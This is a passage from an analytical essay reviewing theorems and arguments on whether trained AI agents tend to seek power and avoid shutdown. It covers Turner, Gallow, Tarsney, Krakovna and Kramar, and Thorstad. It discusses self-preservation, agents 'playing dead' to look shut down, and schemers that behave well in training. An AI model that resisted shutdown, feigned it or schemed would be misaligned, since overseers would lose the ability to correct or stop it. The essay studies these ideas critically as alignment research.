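For any two acts in a one-off decision, randomly sampled desires are as likely to favour one as the other. Gallow finds three biases, which appear only when there are at least three acts or when the agent will have further choices to make.

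One bias favours acts that leave less to chance. A gamble's expected value is an average over several worlds, so it tends to fall nearer the middle than the value of a single world. An act with a certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. Suppose an agent chooses between one certain act and two gambles, each with even odds between two worlds. With normally distributed desires, it picks the certain act about 37 per cent of the time and each gamble about 32 per cent. Gallow gives a similar example with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also proves that, with *n* acts available, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25 per cent for three acts.

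Another bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, but can first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it can choose the better of two worlds. If it changes them, it gets a third world, in which it has the new desires and chooses *a*. When the values of all three worlds come from the same continuous distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times out of three.

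This is the same arithmetic as in the candy problem, and it also produces the third bias, towards acts that allow more choices later. In a game Gallow calls "Take or Wait?", an agent is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes and the same distribution for each, the agent takes the first prize 10 per cent of the time. This holds whether it chooses a plan at the start and sticks to it, or decides afresh each day while anticipating its later choices.

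However, a bias towards options that allow more choices doesn't always favour survival. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. All else equal, an agent that picks a plan at the start is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because so many plans begin with playing. Gallow also doubts that the bias gives an agent reason to eliminate humans, because a world without other agents might require fewer decisions.

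### When similar worlds have similar values

The roulette result depends heavily on independence, the assumption that an agent might value surviving after one round completely differently from surviving after two. Suppose instead that the agent cares only whether it lives or dies. It then takes the safe option at once if it prefers to live and keeps playing if it prefers to die. If we have no information about which it prefers, the two first moves are equally likely, and the bias towards roulette disappears.

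Several readers of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected to the independence assumption because they expected worlds that share features to have similar values. One suggested drawing desires from a Gaussian process, a standard way of generating random functions that give similar inputs similar values. Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked what the right one would be.

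Another reader objected that Gallow's result about pairs of acts doesn't answer the question when the acts are long plans. For example, an agent might be able to make a million small edits to the world, or first improve its technology and then make edits ten times as large. Any particular plan of one kind may be as likely to beat a particular plan of the other as to lose to it, yet nearly all of the best plans could still begin with better technology. Gallow answered that there are two opposing biases, because more plans may pass through a step that opens up further choices, but those plans may also leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader then proposed removing both by making every result certain and giving the agent the same number of choices after either first step.

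If desires are independent across worlds, this change also removes any advantage for technology, because the agent gets the same number of random draws with or without it. The intuition that technology would still be worth having depends on similar worlds having similar values. Suppose one act leads to a choice between two nearly identical worlds and another leads to a choice between two very different ones. If the four worlds' values are independent, the agent is equally likely to choose either act. If the nearly identical worlds always have the same value, the first act offers one draw and the second offers two, so the agent chooses the second act two times out of three.

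The objection therefore weakens the bias towards roulette, where the extra worlds are alike, but it can also create a bias towards technology, where the extra worlds are more varied than those the agent could otherwise reach.

### How far decision theory alone can go

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney weakens the assumptions further. An agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and its utility depends only on the final outcome. Tarsney requires the observer's probability distribution over utility functions to stay the same when utilities are swapped between outcomes, to give nonzero probability to every region of possible utility functions, and to give zero probability to complete indifference between outcomes. He doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

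A relation between positions in the tree is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions.

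Tarsney defines a position's power as the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) an agent can bring about from it. If one position offers everything another does and something more, preferring the first is strictly convergent. If the first also extends the available lotteries in every direction, preferring it is absolutely convergent. For example, extra money or computing power might help an agent with any goal. If so, every agent that isn't completely indifferent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

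Tarsney applies this to survival. A dead agent can't influence anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival offers at least as much as death and usually more. That assumption would fail in Gallow's main model, which treats a world with an idle agent and a world with a dead one as different outcomes, and the agent might prefer either. Much of the apparent disagreement between Tarsney and Gallow comes from what each counts as the same outcome.

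In most real choices, each option closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney therefore also compares positions after relabelling outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do. If the lotteries available from one position contain a relabelled copy of those available from another, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first position as the second. Additional lotteries at the first position do not guarantee that the agent is more likely to choose it. For that guarantee, Tarsney requires the copy to lie strictly inside the larger set, with space around it in every direction.

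If we ignore the delay in the candy problem, the two-thirds figure holds under every distribution Tarsney allows, provided the agent tosses a coin to break ties between waiting and taking the candy.

The main negative result is that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of random agents. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving about 8 per cent for each of the others. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless should choose the first position, which guarantees a perfect outcome. An agent that values only one outcome should choose the second, which gives that outcome a 25 per cent chance instead of 11. Which position random agents usually choose depends on which kind of agent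 is more common, and Tarsney's conditions don't determine that.

The noisy version of the candy problem has the same difficulty. Without some assumption about how common each kind of goal is, there is no general answer to prove, so better proofs alone would not have extended the 2021 theorems to this case.

Tarsney concludes that there is truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but that it may be of limited use for prediction. The claim is more useful when an agent could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Having that much power is almost as good as possible for any utility function, so agents with very different goals should want it unless the downsides of getting it are too great or they expect to do very well without it. If future AI systems instead operate among many competing agents, where nobody can gain that much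 control and trying is dangerous, convergence will be less useful for predicting what they do.

### What the models share

In all these models, an agent tends to prefer the option that lets it pick the best of several outcomes, if its goal might favour any of them and their values vary separately. This explains the effect of the extra ending in the candy problem and the extra shape in Turner's grid, as well as the bias towards waiting in Gallow's game. This tendency doesn't depend on discounted rewards, Markov decision processes or the definition of POWER.

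The claim that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown is less general. It holds in the 2021 model when shutdown is one outcome and continued operation leads to many. A modeller can weaken or reverse it by dividing shutdown into many states, rewarding button presses, or making reward depend only on whether the agent is alive. None of these changes refutes the tendency, since each also changes which goals the model treats as typical. But counting states therefore gives evidence about real agents only when differences between the states match differences in what those agents might want. The claim that the result holds in *every* orbit is even more fragile, because it also needs an exact symmetry that noise can break.

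Turner, Gallow and Tarsney all start from a population of goals that doesn't favour some outcomes over others. Their agreement therefore can't be used to answer Thorstad's objection that an agent's values could not easily have been just any permutation of its actual values. Whether a trained system's values could easily have been any such permutation depends on its training.

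## From most reward functions to a likely trained agent

The power-seeking theorems count reward functions. To conclude that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown, one also needs to know how likely training is to produce each reward function. Turner and colleagues define "most" by giving every member of an orbit the same weight, but they caution in a footnote that some members may be "more empirically likely to be specified" than others. They add in their discussion that "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function", but they still suspect that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

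### How uneven the odds have to be

Suppose someone has asked a robot to shut down. It can shut down, deliver parcels or sort parcels, and its choice is permanent. Its goal assigns rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order. As with death in the Pac-Man example, shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six orders, so the robot shuts down a third of the time if all six are equally likely.

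Now suppose the designers wanted a robot that shuts down on request, and their training usually works. Each of the two orders with shutdown on top has a probability of 40 per cent, and each of the other four has 5 per cent, so the robot shuts down 80 per cent of the time. The theorem remains true, because the robot would still stay on under four of the six orders, but it no longer describes what the robot will probably do.

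The larger the majority of reward functions that favour staying on, the more uneven the odds can be before the conclusion fails. Suppose that in every orbit at least *n* times as many reward functions favour staying on as favour shutdown, and that no member of an orbit is more than *k* times as likely as any other. Staying on is then at least *n*/*k* times as likely as shutdown. In the robot example *n* is 2 and *k* is 8, so the lower bound is a quarter, and staying on is exactly a quarter as likely as shutdown.

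Learning could reverse the theorems' result even when *n* is large. If the robot had a thousand alternatives to shutdown, the orders that favour shutdown would have to be more than a thousand times as likely as the others, on average, to do this, but learning often produces much larger biases than that. For example, only one of the 17,576 strings of three letters spells "cat", yet a child who has learned the word gets it right nearly every time. If the alphabet had fifty letters, a random guess would be much less likely to be right, but the child would do about as well as before.

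### Thorstad's eight values

Thorstad presses this objection with the main example from the 2021 paper. The full example has eight states: the central state, the dead end that represents shutdown, and, on each side, an entrance and two further states. Thorstad imagines an agent that assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of the further states on the left, 1 to each of those on the right, and 0 to everything else. This agent shuts down. If shutdown swaps values with one of the further states on the right, the agent goes right instead. If it swaps with one on the left, the agent goes left.

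There are 1,680 ways to arrange these eight numbers. For a very patient agent, shutdown is the single best outcome under 321 of them and ties for best under 149. Some other outcome is better than shutdown under the remaining 1,210. Thorstad calls such facts "motivationally inert", because the agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

A defender of the theorems can reply that the claim is about which agents training could easily have produced. On this external reading, designers who train many agents should expect most of them to avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural reading, but doubts that the other arrangements could easily have come about.

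He gives the example of someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. It isn't plausible that a slightly different upbringing would have swapped the two numbers. If blackmail, valued at −150, and murder, valued at −500, are also options, the share of ways of assigning the values to the outcomes that favour helping falls from a half to a quarter, but the person is hardly more likely to commit a crime.

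The example counts against the general inference for the same reason as the spelling example, but it doesn't establish that a trained AI system resembles a decent person more than a person who guesses. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent could learn from quite imperfect data that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But this infers what an agent wants from what it can work out. A machine that wants only paperclips could know that people would prefer it to shut down.

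Thorstad makes a similar argument about language models. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that training can teach a model to recognise plans that people would find abhorrent, but weaker evidence about what the model would do if it had the means to act.

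The known cases of unintended goals suggest that the goals training could easily have produced are ones that would have led to similar behaviour during training. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Nobody intended that goal, but it wasn't a random rearrangement of the intended one, since keys had been useful throughout training. There may be many goals that training could easily have produced, and some may favour avoiding shutdown, but an orbit is a poor guide to which goals those are.

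"Could easily have produced" can also mean, more exactly, how often a goal would turn up if designers repeated the training many times with small changes. This is difficult to measure because goals are hard to observe. It is much easier to observe whether a neural network gives correct answers on new data, and the result of repeating the training is well known in that case.

### The parallel with overfitting

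A schemer behaves well in training while planning to pursue other goals later. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticize the argument that, because schemers can have a much wider range of goals than non-schemers, training will probably produce one. Their criticism uses *overfitting*, which is when a network matches its training data but does badly on new data. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, quotes their criticism at length and agrees with it.

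Belrose and Pope construct an argument of the same form that predicts overfitting, although networks with many parameters often generalize well in practice. A network that generalizes beyond its training data has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything with new data. More functions overfit than generalize, so by this argument training should produce networks that overfit. Many people once expected this of networks with many parameters.

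One example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function picked at random from all those that fit the training examples would get only about one in 20,000 of the other problems right. The proportion of these functions that get more than half of the test problems right is so small that standard high-precision software can't compute it. Yet trained networks did generalize to the test problems.

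Part of the explanation may be that training adjusts parameters rather than choosing directly among functions, and many parameter settings can produce the same function. Suppose a network has a single parameter between 0 and 1. Every setting below 0.9 makes it add correctly, and the rest of the range is divided among 10,000 functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. Only one of the 10,001 functions generalizes, but a random setting produces it 90 per cent of the time.

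Turner concludes that a sound argument would have to compare volumes of parameter settings, which is much harder than counting functions. He reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who has used counting arguments about scheming, agreed that counting functions is invalid. Hubinger said his own arguments were about parameter settings, or about a standard rule that gives shorter programs more weight. Turner answered that nobody understands the space of parameter settings well enough to argue from it, and that weighting programs by length has even less to do with neural networks than counting functions does. Even a correct comparison of volumes might not be enough, since training starts from particular settings and changes them step by step.

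The power-seeking theorems are about reward functions rather than the functions that networks compute, but the inference from "most" to "likely" is the same in both cases. The overfitting example therefore shows that "most" is not enough on its own to establish "likely".

A more careful version of the argument treats the count as a default. In the general form described in an online essay, *counting arguments in ai safety*, if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we are more likely to get an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Turner and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to cases where there is no prior information. This version is more defensible, but the default depends on what one counts. In the one-parameter example, counting functions leads one to expect failure, while counting settings leads one to expect success, and having no prior information gives no reason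 to prefer either method. People who train AI systems also have some information about how training works, so the default rarely applies to them.

The parallel leaves open whether trained agents will avoid shutdown. Experiments established that networks often generalize, and only similar evidence could establish that their goals do too. Researchers usually test for overfitting with new examples of the same kind as the training examples, such as further addition problems, whereas the worry about shutdown concerns situations of a different kind. A network can do well on new examples of a familiar kind and still fail in those situations.

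### Goals that fit the training

In the video game CoinRun, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Its behaviour in training had been consistent with at least two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end, and only a new kind of level could distinguish between them.

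Krakovna and Kramar build on this example in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define a *training-compatible goal* as a reward function under which the trained agent's action is the best available in every state it visited during training. They then ask what an agent with such a goal would do in a new situation where it can choose to shut down.

In their model, shutting down always leads to a terminal state that the agent never visited in training. The other actions lead to other states that are also new to it. Some of these are *recurrent*, which means that the agent can follow a policy that keeps returning to them. Let *n* be the number of reachable recurrent states for which the agent's total discounted visits can exceed one. The theorem shows that, in every orbit, at least *n* times as many training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown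 as lead it to shut down. If training picks one of these goals uniformly at random, then, ignoring ties, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90 per cent when *n* is nine.

The proof again works by swapping rewards. Suppose that instead of shutting down, the agent can go to a workshop and stay there for ever. At γ = 0.9, the workshop's reward counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times. The shutdown reward counts once, because in this model the agent receives it only on arrival. If the rewards are 20 for shutdown and 1 for the workshop, the agent compares 20 with 10 and shuts down. If we swap the rewards, it compares 1 with 200 and goes to the workshop. The agent never visited either state in training, so the swapped goal fits its training behaviour just as well. Each of the *n* recurrent states allows a different swap, because the high reward moves to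 that state.

The theorem and the probability that Krakovna and Kramar derive from it rest on these assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal, and a reward function can represent it. Whether training produces anything of this kind is a separate dispute.
- Training picks the goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible ones.
- The agent acts optimally for that goal, even in a situation it has never met.
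- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The discount rate is high enough for at least one recurrent state to count more than once.
- The agent can't get back to any state from its training once it is in the new situation.
- The shutdown state is new too, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that has practised shutting down.

The result depends heavily on the range of the rewards and on whether the agent receives shutdown's reward once or at every step. Suppose the workshop is the only alternative to shutdown, so that neither side has more outcomes, and both rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If shutdown's reward is received only once, then at γ = 0.9 the agent shuts down only if that reward is more than ten times the workshop's, which happens 5 per cent of the time. If the rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead, the agent shuts down 95 per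 cent of the time, to avoid repeated penalties. If the agent received shutdown's reward at every step, as in the 2021 model, the figure would be 50 per cent in both cases.

The model combines the effect of the number of outcomes on each side, which the earlier theorems isolate, with the effect of a longer life, which brings more reward when rewards can't be negative and stop after shutdown. The effect of a longer life would be enough to make a very patient agent avoid shutdown under almost any such reward function, even if there were only one alternative to shutdown.

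The condition about familiar states is also restrictive. A robot that ignores a request to shut down can often go back to its ordinary work, which is familiar from training. The theorem then doesn't apply as it stands, even though a robot that had learned to value that work might have an obvious reason to keep going.

The proof also wrongly assumes that training places no constraints on the rewards of unvisited states. Suppose a robot did all its training indoors, next to an unlocked door to a garden, and never went out. If its goal had given the garden an enormous reward, leaving would have been the best action, so the robot's behaviour rules that goal out even though the robot never saw the garden. One can repair the proof by assuming that no action available during training leads to the new states, or by comparing only outcomes that occurred in training. But in realistic cases, the available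 actions that an agent did not take are also evidence about its goal.

### An unattended snake

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) focuses on the uniform draw, which he calls Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward. He notes that "uniformly" isn't well defined for an infinite set of reward functions without some further choice, though one could limit the set by bounding and rounding the rewards. His main objection is that the assumption is false of leading AI systems.

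Suppose you come across somebody's unattended pet albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. You have never been in this situation, but you have learned not to steal goats or garden snakes, so you walk away. An agent that satisfied the assumption would have learned nothing relevant. It would be no more likely to walk away than to steal the snake, and each further kind of misconduct available would lower the chance that it walked away. Thorstad argues that real systems learn to recognize general features such as theft, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. An agent could likewise learn to honour shutdown requests in general, and then honour one in a state it has never visited.

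This seems right as a criticism of the uniform draw. Swapping rewards between individual new states produces goals that assign unrelated rewards to very similar situations, and a system that learns general features would rarely acquire such goals. The number of new states is therefore weak evidence of how likely the agent is to avoid shutdown, just as extra squares in Turner's coordinate grid gave the agent no new reason to go right.

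But an agent that generalizes from features can still learn the wrong one, as the CoinRun agent did with the end of the level. An assistant trained only on requests to complete tasks could learn to value either finishing the task or doing what the user asks, because both goals fit its training equally well. The two goals lead to different behavior when the user asks the assistant to stop halfway through, however many other states it could reach. Thorstad agrees it is reasonable to worry that current training includes too few shutdown requests, and he thinks adding more would improve safety, but he denies that the theorem supports this worry.

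He also notes that Krakovna and Kramar don't argue that situations like the one in their model are common, or that they would involve catastrophic behaviour. Without the uniform draw, their result still shows that even flawless behaviour in training doesn't rule out goals that favour avoiding shutdown in new situations, but it gives no probability for such goals.

### Small changes and playing dead

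Krakovna's model puts the agent in a situation that shares no states with its training. The later paper *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) instead examines whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will still do so in a slightly different one.

Their first result concerns near-optimal policies for a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of the optimal value shuts down after at most *N* steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down after at most *N* + 1 steps on average. Two states count as similar if they offer similar rewards and lead, with similar probabilities, to similar states.

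The result holds only if no other state closely resembles shutdown. To show what can happen otherwise, Gunter and colleagues add a state where almost nothing happens, but where the agent can earn a tiny reward and has a tiny chance at each step of returning to the rest of the environment. Every action that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this state instead. By their measure the environment has hardly changed, but nearly optimal agents now never shut down. They do what Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". If the chance of returning is one in a million per step, such an agent will look shut down for a million steps on average before it resumes its activities.

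Their second result covers any fixed policy whose behaviour changes smoothly with its input. They apply it to language models by treating the model's internal representation of a text as part of the state and each word or word fragment it produces as an action. They prove that small enough changes to the environment can't cause a sudden drop in the probability of eventual shutdown, and they put a limit on how fast it can fall. With a single shutdown state, the drop is smaller than the size of the change multiplied by

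1/(1 − λ) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)).

Here λ is a number below 1 that is closer to 1 when the agent can run for longer before it shuts down. The multiplier is 110 at λ = 0.9 and 10,100 at λ = 0.99, so the guarantee weakens quickly for agents that run for a long time. The measure of change also grows with the number of states, and a language model has a very large number of states.

Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to matter in practice. They also expect the second guarantee to weaken as models improve, because a more capable model is better at telling a test from real use and will represent the two more differently. Their definition of safety requires only that the agent shuts down eventually, so an agent could resist for a long time first, and adding a small chance of shutdown at every step makes any environment count as safe.

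Most real deployment probably lies between these two models. An assistant in ordinary use meets situations that differ from its training by more than the stability theorems allow, but still have much in common with it. The stability results also don't help identify an agent's goal. The first assumes that we already know the reward function, and the second takes the policy as given.

### A filter followed by a draw

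The 2021 theorems give every permutation of a reward function equal weight. Krakovna and Kramar first discard the goals that don't fit the agent's behaviour in training, then give equal weight to those that remain. The first step represents part of training, because it accounts for what the training data rule out. The equal weighting replaces a model of the rest of training, including the network's design, its starting parameters and the way the algorithm adjusts them. These determine what a network does in cases the data leave open.

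The addition example illustrates how much this can matter. The training problems ruled out only a tiny part of what the network might have done on the other pairs of numbers, and a uniform draw from what was left would almost certainly have produced a useless network. Training produced a good one, so modelling it as a filter followed by a uniform draw would have given the wrong prediction, with nearly all of the error coming from the draw.

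So Krakovna and Kramar have made one idealization less extreme, but they have mostly moved it to the states that decide whether the agent shuts down. Their filter excludes nothing for those states, so the equal weighting of permutations is as strong an assumption there as it was in 2021. Hamilton kept Fisher's factor when he corrected Fisher's assumption of population-wide competition for mates. Correcting the uniform draw, however, may make the number of alternatives irrelevant, as it is for the child who can spell.

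Whether the power-seeking theorems matter for AI systems depends on how likely training is to produce each of the goals that fit the training data equally well. A model of training would have to derive these probabilities from the data, the network and the learning algorithm. Neither Krakovna and Kramar nor Gunter and colleagues attempt this.

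## How the lead author came to qualify the theorems

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the 2021 and 2022 papers, concluded that theorems about most reward functions reveal little about what training will produce. He reached this view in several steps between 2019 and 2024. He made the statements described here alone, except for one he made with Prasad Tadepalli, so they don't necessarily represent the views of his other co-authors.

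### A partly circular theorem

Turner and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 3 December 2019. By the end of that month Turner had published a correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. Rohin Shah, a co-author, and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had noticed a problem with his interpretation of one theorem, though not with its proof.

The theorem divided a state's POWER among the options available there. In the candy problem with uniform rewards, a very patient agent gets the best of three endings, so POWER at the start is 3/4. Candy is the best ending a third of the time and therefore contributes 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, while the two endings beyond wait contribute the other 1/2. According to the theorem, if one set of options contributes 2*K* times as much POWER as another, it is at least *K* times as likely to contain the best option. (The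 2 is there because an option's average reward, when that option is the best, can be anywhere from 1/2 to 1.)

Turner called this link "a bit tautological". Calculating the contributions of 1/4 and 1/2 requires already knowing that candy is optimal a third of the time. The theorem's conclusion, that waiting is at least as likely to be optimal as taking the candy, is a weaker version of that fact.

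He had also hoped to prove that agents seek out the most powerful states wherever they start. Shah suggested a counterexample in which going to trade school before college keeps an extra career open, but going straight to college is better for most goals. The detour counterexample in the 2021 paper has the same form.

Turner softened the wording of his original announcement and limited his claims to very patient agents in cases like staying alive in Pac-Man. The 2021 version of the paper went further and replaced the circular link with conditions that can be checked without already knowing what is optimal, such as the fork in the road. These changes did not affect the assumption that an agent's goal is its reward function.

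### The dispute about spherical cows

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to the whole approach in an online discussion with Turner. Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on where training starts. If an agent can already make long-term plans but has no goals yet, training it on a random reward function probably would give it such goals. A neural network that starts with random parameters would more likely get stuck early with mediocre behaviour and never represent anything as a goal. Ngo added that people choose the rewards at every stage, so they might develop very intelligent agents that lack whatever large-scale ambition requires.

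Turner agreed that the path of training matters and explained that he had mostly been discussing optimal policies. Ngo thought that focusing on optimal policies was the mistake. He argued that if we judge humans by reproductive success, the optimal human would probably be born knowing a vast amount, which doesn't help predict how people actually behave.

Turner gave two reasons for studying optimal policies anyway. Researchers often use algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, so anyone whose safety proposal fails for such a policy needs a good explanation of why it would work before the algorithm gets there. Optimal behaviour is also easier to analyse than nearly optimal behaviour, so it is a sensible place to begin.

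Ngo rejected both. The convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate entry for every state, and Turner had already conceded in a footnote that nobody uses those for serious tasks. One can also understand a suboptimal system without understanding the optimum. Ngo knew almost nothing about optimal play in *StarCraft*, but could still say confidently that AlphaStar, a program that plays the game well, would not take over the world.

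At this point Turner compared the dispute to an argument about spherical cows, the physicist's stock example of a crude model. Real cows aren't spheres, but someone who models a cow as a sphere to work out how it would roll downhill, and then asks which differences matter, will get further than someone who refuses to think about spheres. He was defending the theorems as a first draft, to be made more realistic later.

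Ngo answered that a model isn't useful just because it is simple, and that some abstractions, such as behaviourism, leave the people who study them understanding the world less well than before. Ngo argued that the optimal policies in the theorems were not skill at a task but "a cheat sheet", which happens to look like skill in very simple cases. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything anyone could say. Ngo thought studying optimal policies to learn about AI was much like studying Blockhead to learn about intelligence.

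In the addition example from the previous section, a table with the right answer to every problem of up to four digits would match the answers of a network that had learned to add perfectly. But nobody could predict from the table alone which mistakes a half-trained network would make, or what it would do with five-digit numbers.

Ngo also used the spherical cow analogy. He suggested that Turner had only been able to model the cow as a sphere by making its weight infinite. In this analogy, the model seemed to predict that the cow would roll downhill, but it actually predicted that the cow would collapse into a black hole and swallow the hill. This is close to Rice's worry about models whose results depend on their false parts.

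Turner replied by separating two arguments about optimal agents. Suppose the laws of physics would make an agent all-powerful if it carried out some extremely convoluted series of actions. Nearly every optimal agent would do so at once, but it would be foolish to expect this of a real agent, which would have to find the series first. The argument about avoiding shutdown is different because, for most reward functions, even a person can think of something better than being shut down, so a superintelligent agent could too. Turner therefore predicted that capable but imperfect agents would tend to resist shutdown. He could make this prediction without knowing what else such an agent would do, just as he could predict that Garry Kasparov wouldn't let him win at chess in two moves without knowing how Kasparov would open.

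This is a good answer to the black-hole objection, and the 2022 paper supports it. An agent that chooses badly still tends to avoid shutdown, as long as it can find and reach the alternatives. Ngo's network with random parameters might not be able to do that, but a system capable enough to worry us probably could.

Before leaving the discussion, Ngo raised a separate problem. Instrumental convergence concerns what an agent does after training to pursue the goals it has learned, and those goals may be nothing like reward functions. Neural networks might readily learn to follow rules but only rarely learn to plan towards outcomes, in which case agents trained on almost any reward function could do well without developing convergent instrumental goals. Turner agreed that this was important and said the theorems assume that the goal an agent learns matches the reward it was trained on. He remained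 highly sceptical that studying the theorems would make anyone reason worse.

In a note he later added to the discussion, Turner wrote that Ngo had been "very right" to call thinking about optimal policies misguided, and that failing to listen had been a serious error that made his work much less useful. He still believed the theorems were interesting as results about the utility functions inside agents that plan, defined over the outcomes those agents represent to themselves. He did not think the theorems' results about policies optimal for a reward function were a guide to trained agents.

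The note concedes more than the exchange required. Turner's argument about shutdown holds up reasonably well against the objection that real agents are far from optimal, but neither it nor the 2022 theorems answer the objection that learned goals may not resemble reward functions.

Turner already had doubts about maximization in 2021, though for a different reason. On AXRP, he called it an "improper frame" for making advanced AI safe. He thought very few objectives would lead to an acceptable outcome if an AI picked whichever outcome scored best, and he cited the 2021 paper in support. He also doubted that maximizing an objective was a good description of human beings. At this stage he was using the theorems to argue against building maximizers, and had not yet denied that reinforcement learning builds them.

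### What reward does during training

He did so in 2022, in an essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. The argument starts from how training changes a network. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a program in state *s* takes an action *a* and receives a reward *R*. The algorithm then adjusts each parameter θ by

α · R · (the slope of log π(*a* | *s*) with respect to θ).

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the program takes that action in that state, and α is a fixed learning rate. The slope determines which way to move θ to make the action more likely, and the reward determines how far.

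Suppose an agent in the wait state of the candy problem has one parameter, θ, and chooses chocolate with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). With θ = 0, it chooses chocolate half the time. The slope for chocolate is then 0.5, so if α = 1 and the agent receives 0.9 for the chocolate, θ rises to 0.45 and the probability to 61 per cent. A reward of 1.8 would have raised θ to 0.9 and the probability to 71 per cent. Only θ remains after the update. The agent has become more likely to take the chocolate, but it doesn't represent reward and has no preference for getting more of it.

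If the agent had chosen the hug every time, the reward for chocolate would never have been used in the calculation. But an optimal policy depends on the rewards of all the endings, including those no agent has ever tried.

Turner therefore compares reward to a learning rate that varies from one experience to the next. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he adds that practical algorithms scale the update by the *advantage*, or how much better an action turned out than expected, but this doesn't change the argument. Researchers usually say that the point of reinforcement learning is to train agents that maximize reward. In Turner's view, this describes the designers' purpose, and people have mistaken it for a finding about the trained agents' goals.

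A large network could still learn to pursue reward. If chocolate always earns the highest score, a network that likes chocolate and a network that works out what will score highest behave identically in training and receive the same updates, so the update rule can't determine which one training will produce. Turner acknowledges one fairly strong reason to expect the second kind. Human brains seem to use a form of reinforcement learning, and people often care about something closely correlated with its reward signal.

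The argument matters for the power-seeking theorems because the 2021 paper uses R as both the reward and the goal. Permuting R therefore changes what an optimal agent pursues, by definition. In training, permuting the rewards changes the updates to the network, which may or may not change the goals it forms. A result that holds for most reward functions therefore does not automatically hold for most of the goals that agents trained on them would have.

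### Corrections to the two papers

In the first footnote of the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli write that they use "reward function" somewhat loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals, and they cite Turner's essay for the reasons. They explain that reward changes how a network generalizes but doesn't ensure that the network will try to obtain reward in situations unlike its training.

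Later in the same paper they describe a more careful route from the theorems to trained agents, which they label speculation. A very capable agent may come to pursue goals it represents internally. Training it with different rewards would presumably give it different goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. Designers could then redirect the agent by changing the rewards, and for most settings of the reward function the agent would tend to seek power.

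This version is an improvement because it treats reward as a cause of the agent's goal instead of as the goal itself. But it needs different rewards to produce goals that differ in the right way. If training with every one of the rewards produced an agent that wanted approval, for example, permuting the rewards wouldn't change the agent's goal, and we couldn't predict its behavior by counting reward functions.

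Turner also reported adding disclaimers about the reward essay to the 2021 paper. They are almost certainly in the tenth version, posted on 28 January 2023. The ninth version, from 3 December 2021, predates the essay, so it and earlier versions lack the disclaimers. At the top of an older article introducing the theorems, Turner added a warning that treating reward functions as specifications of goals is a potentially damaging misconception.

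When he presented the 2022 paper online, Turner wrote that the 2021 paper makes this mistake very strongly and the later one less so. He had been reluctant to publicize the new result because he thought the usual worries about utility maximization were subtly misguided and feared reinforcing them. He still considered the theorems informative about systems that "care about things", such as a system that chooses plans by how many diamonds they lead to. He remained proud of the first paper, but recommended the second for explaining the risk of power-seeking to other machine learning researchers, because it might apply to realistic agents.

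### "Irrelevant counting arguments"

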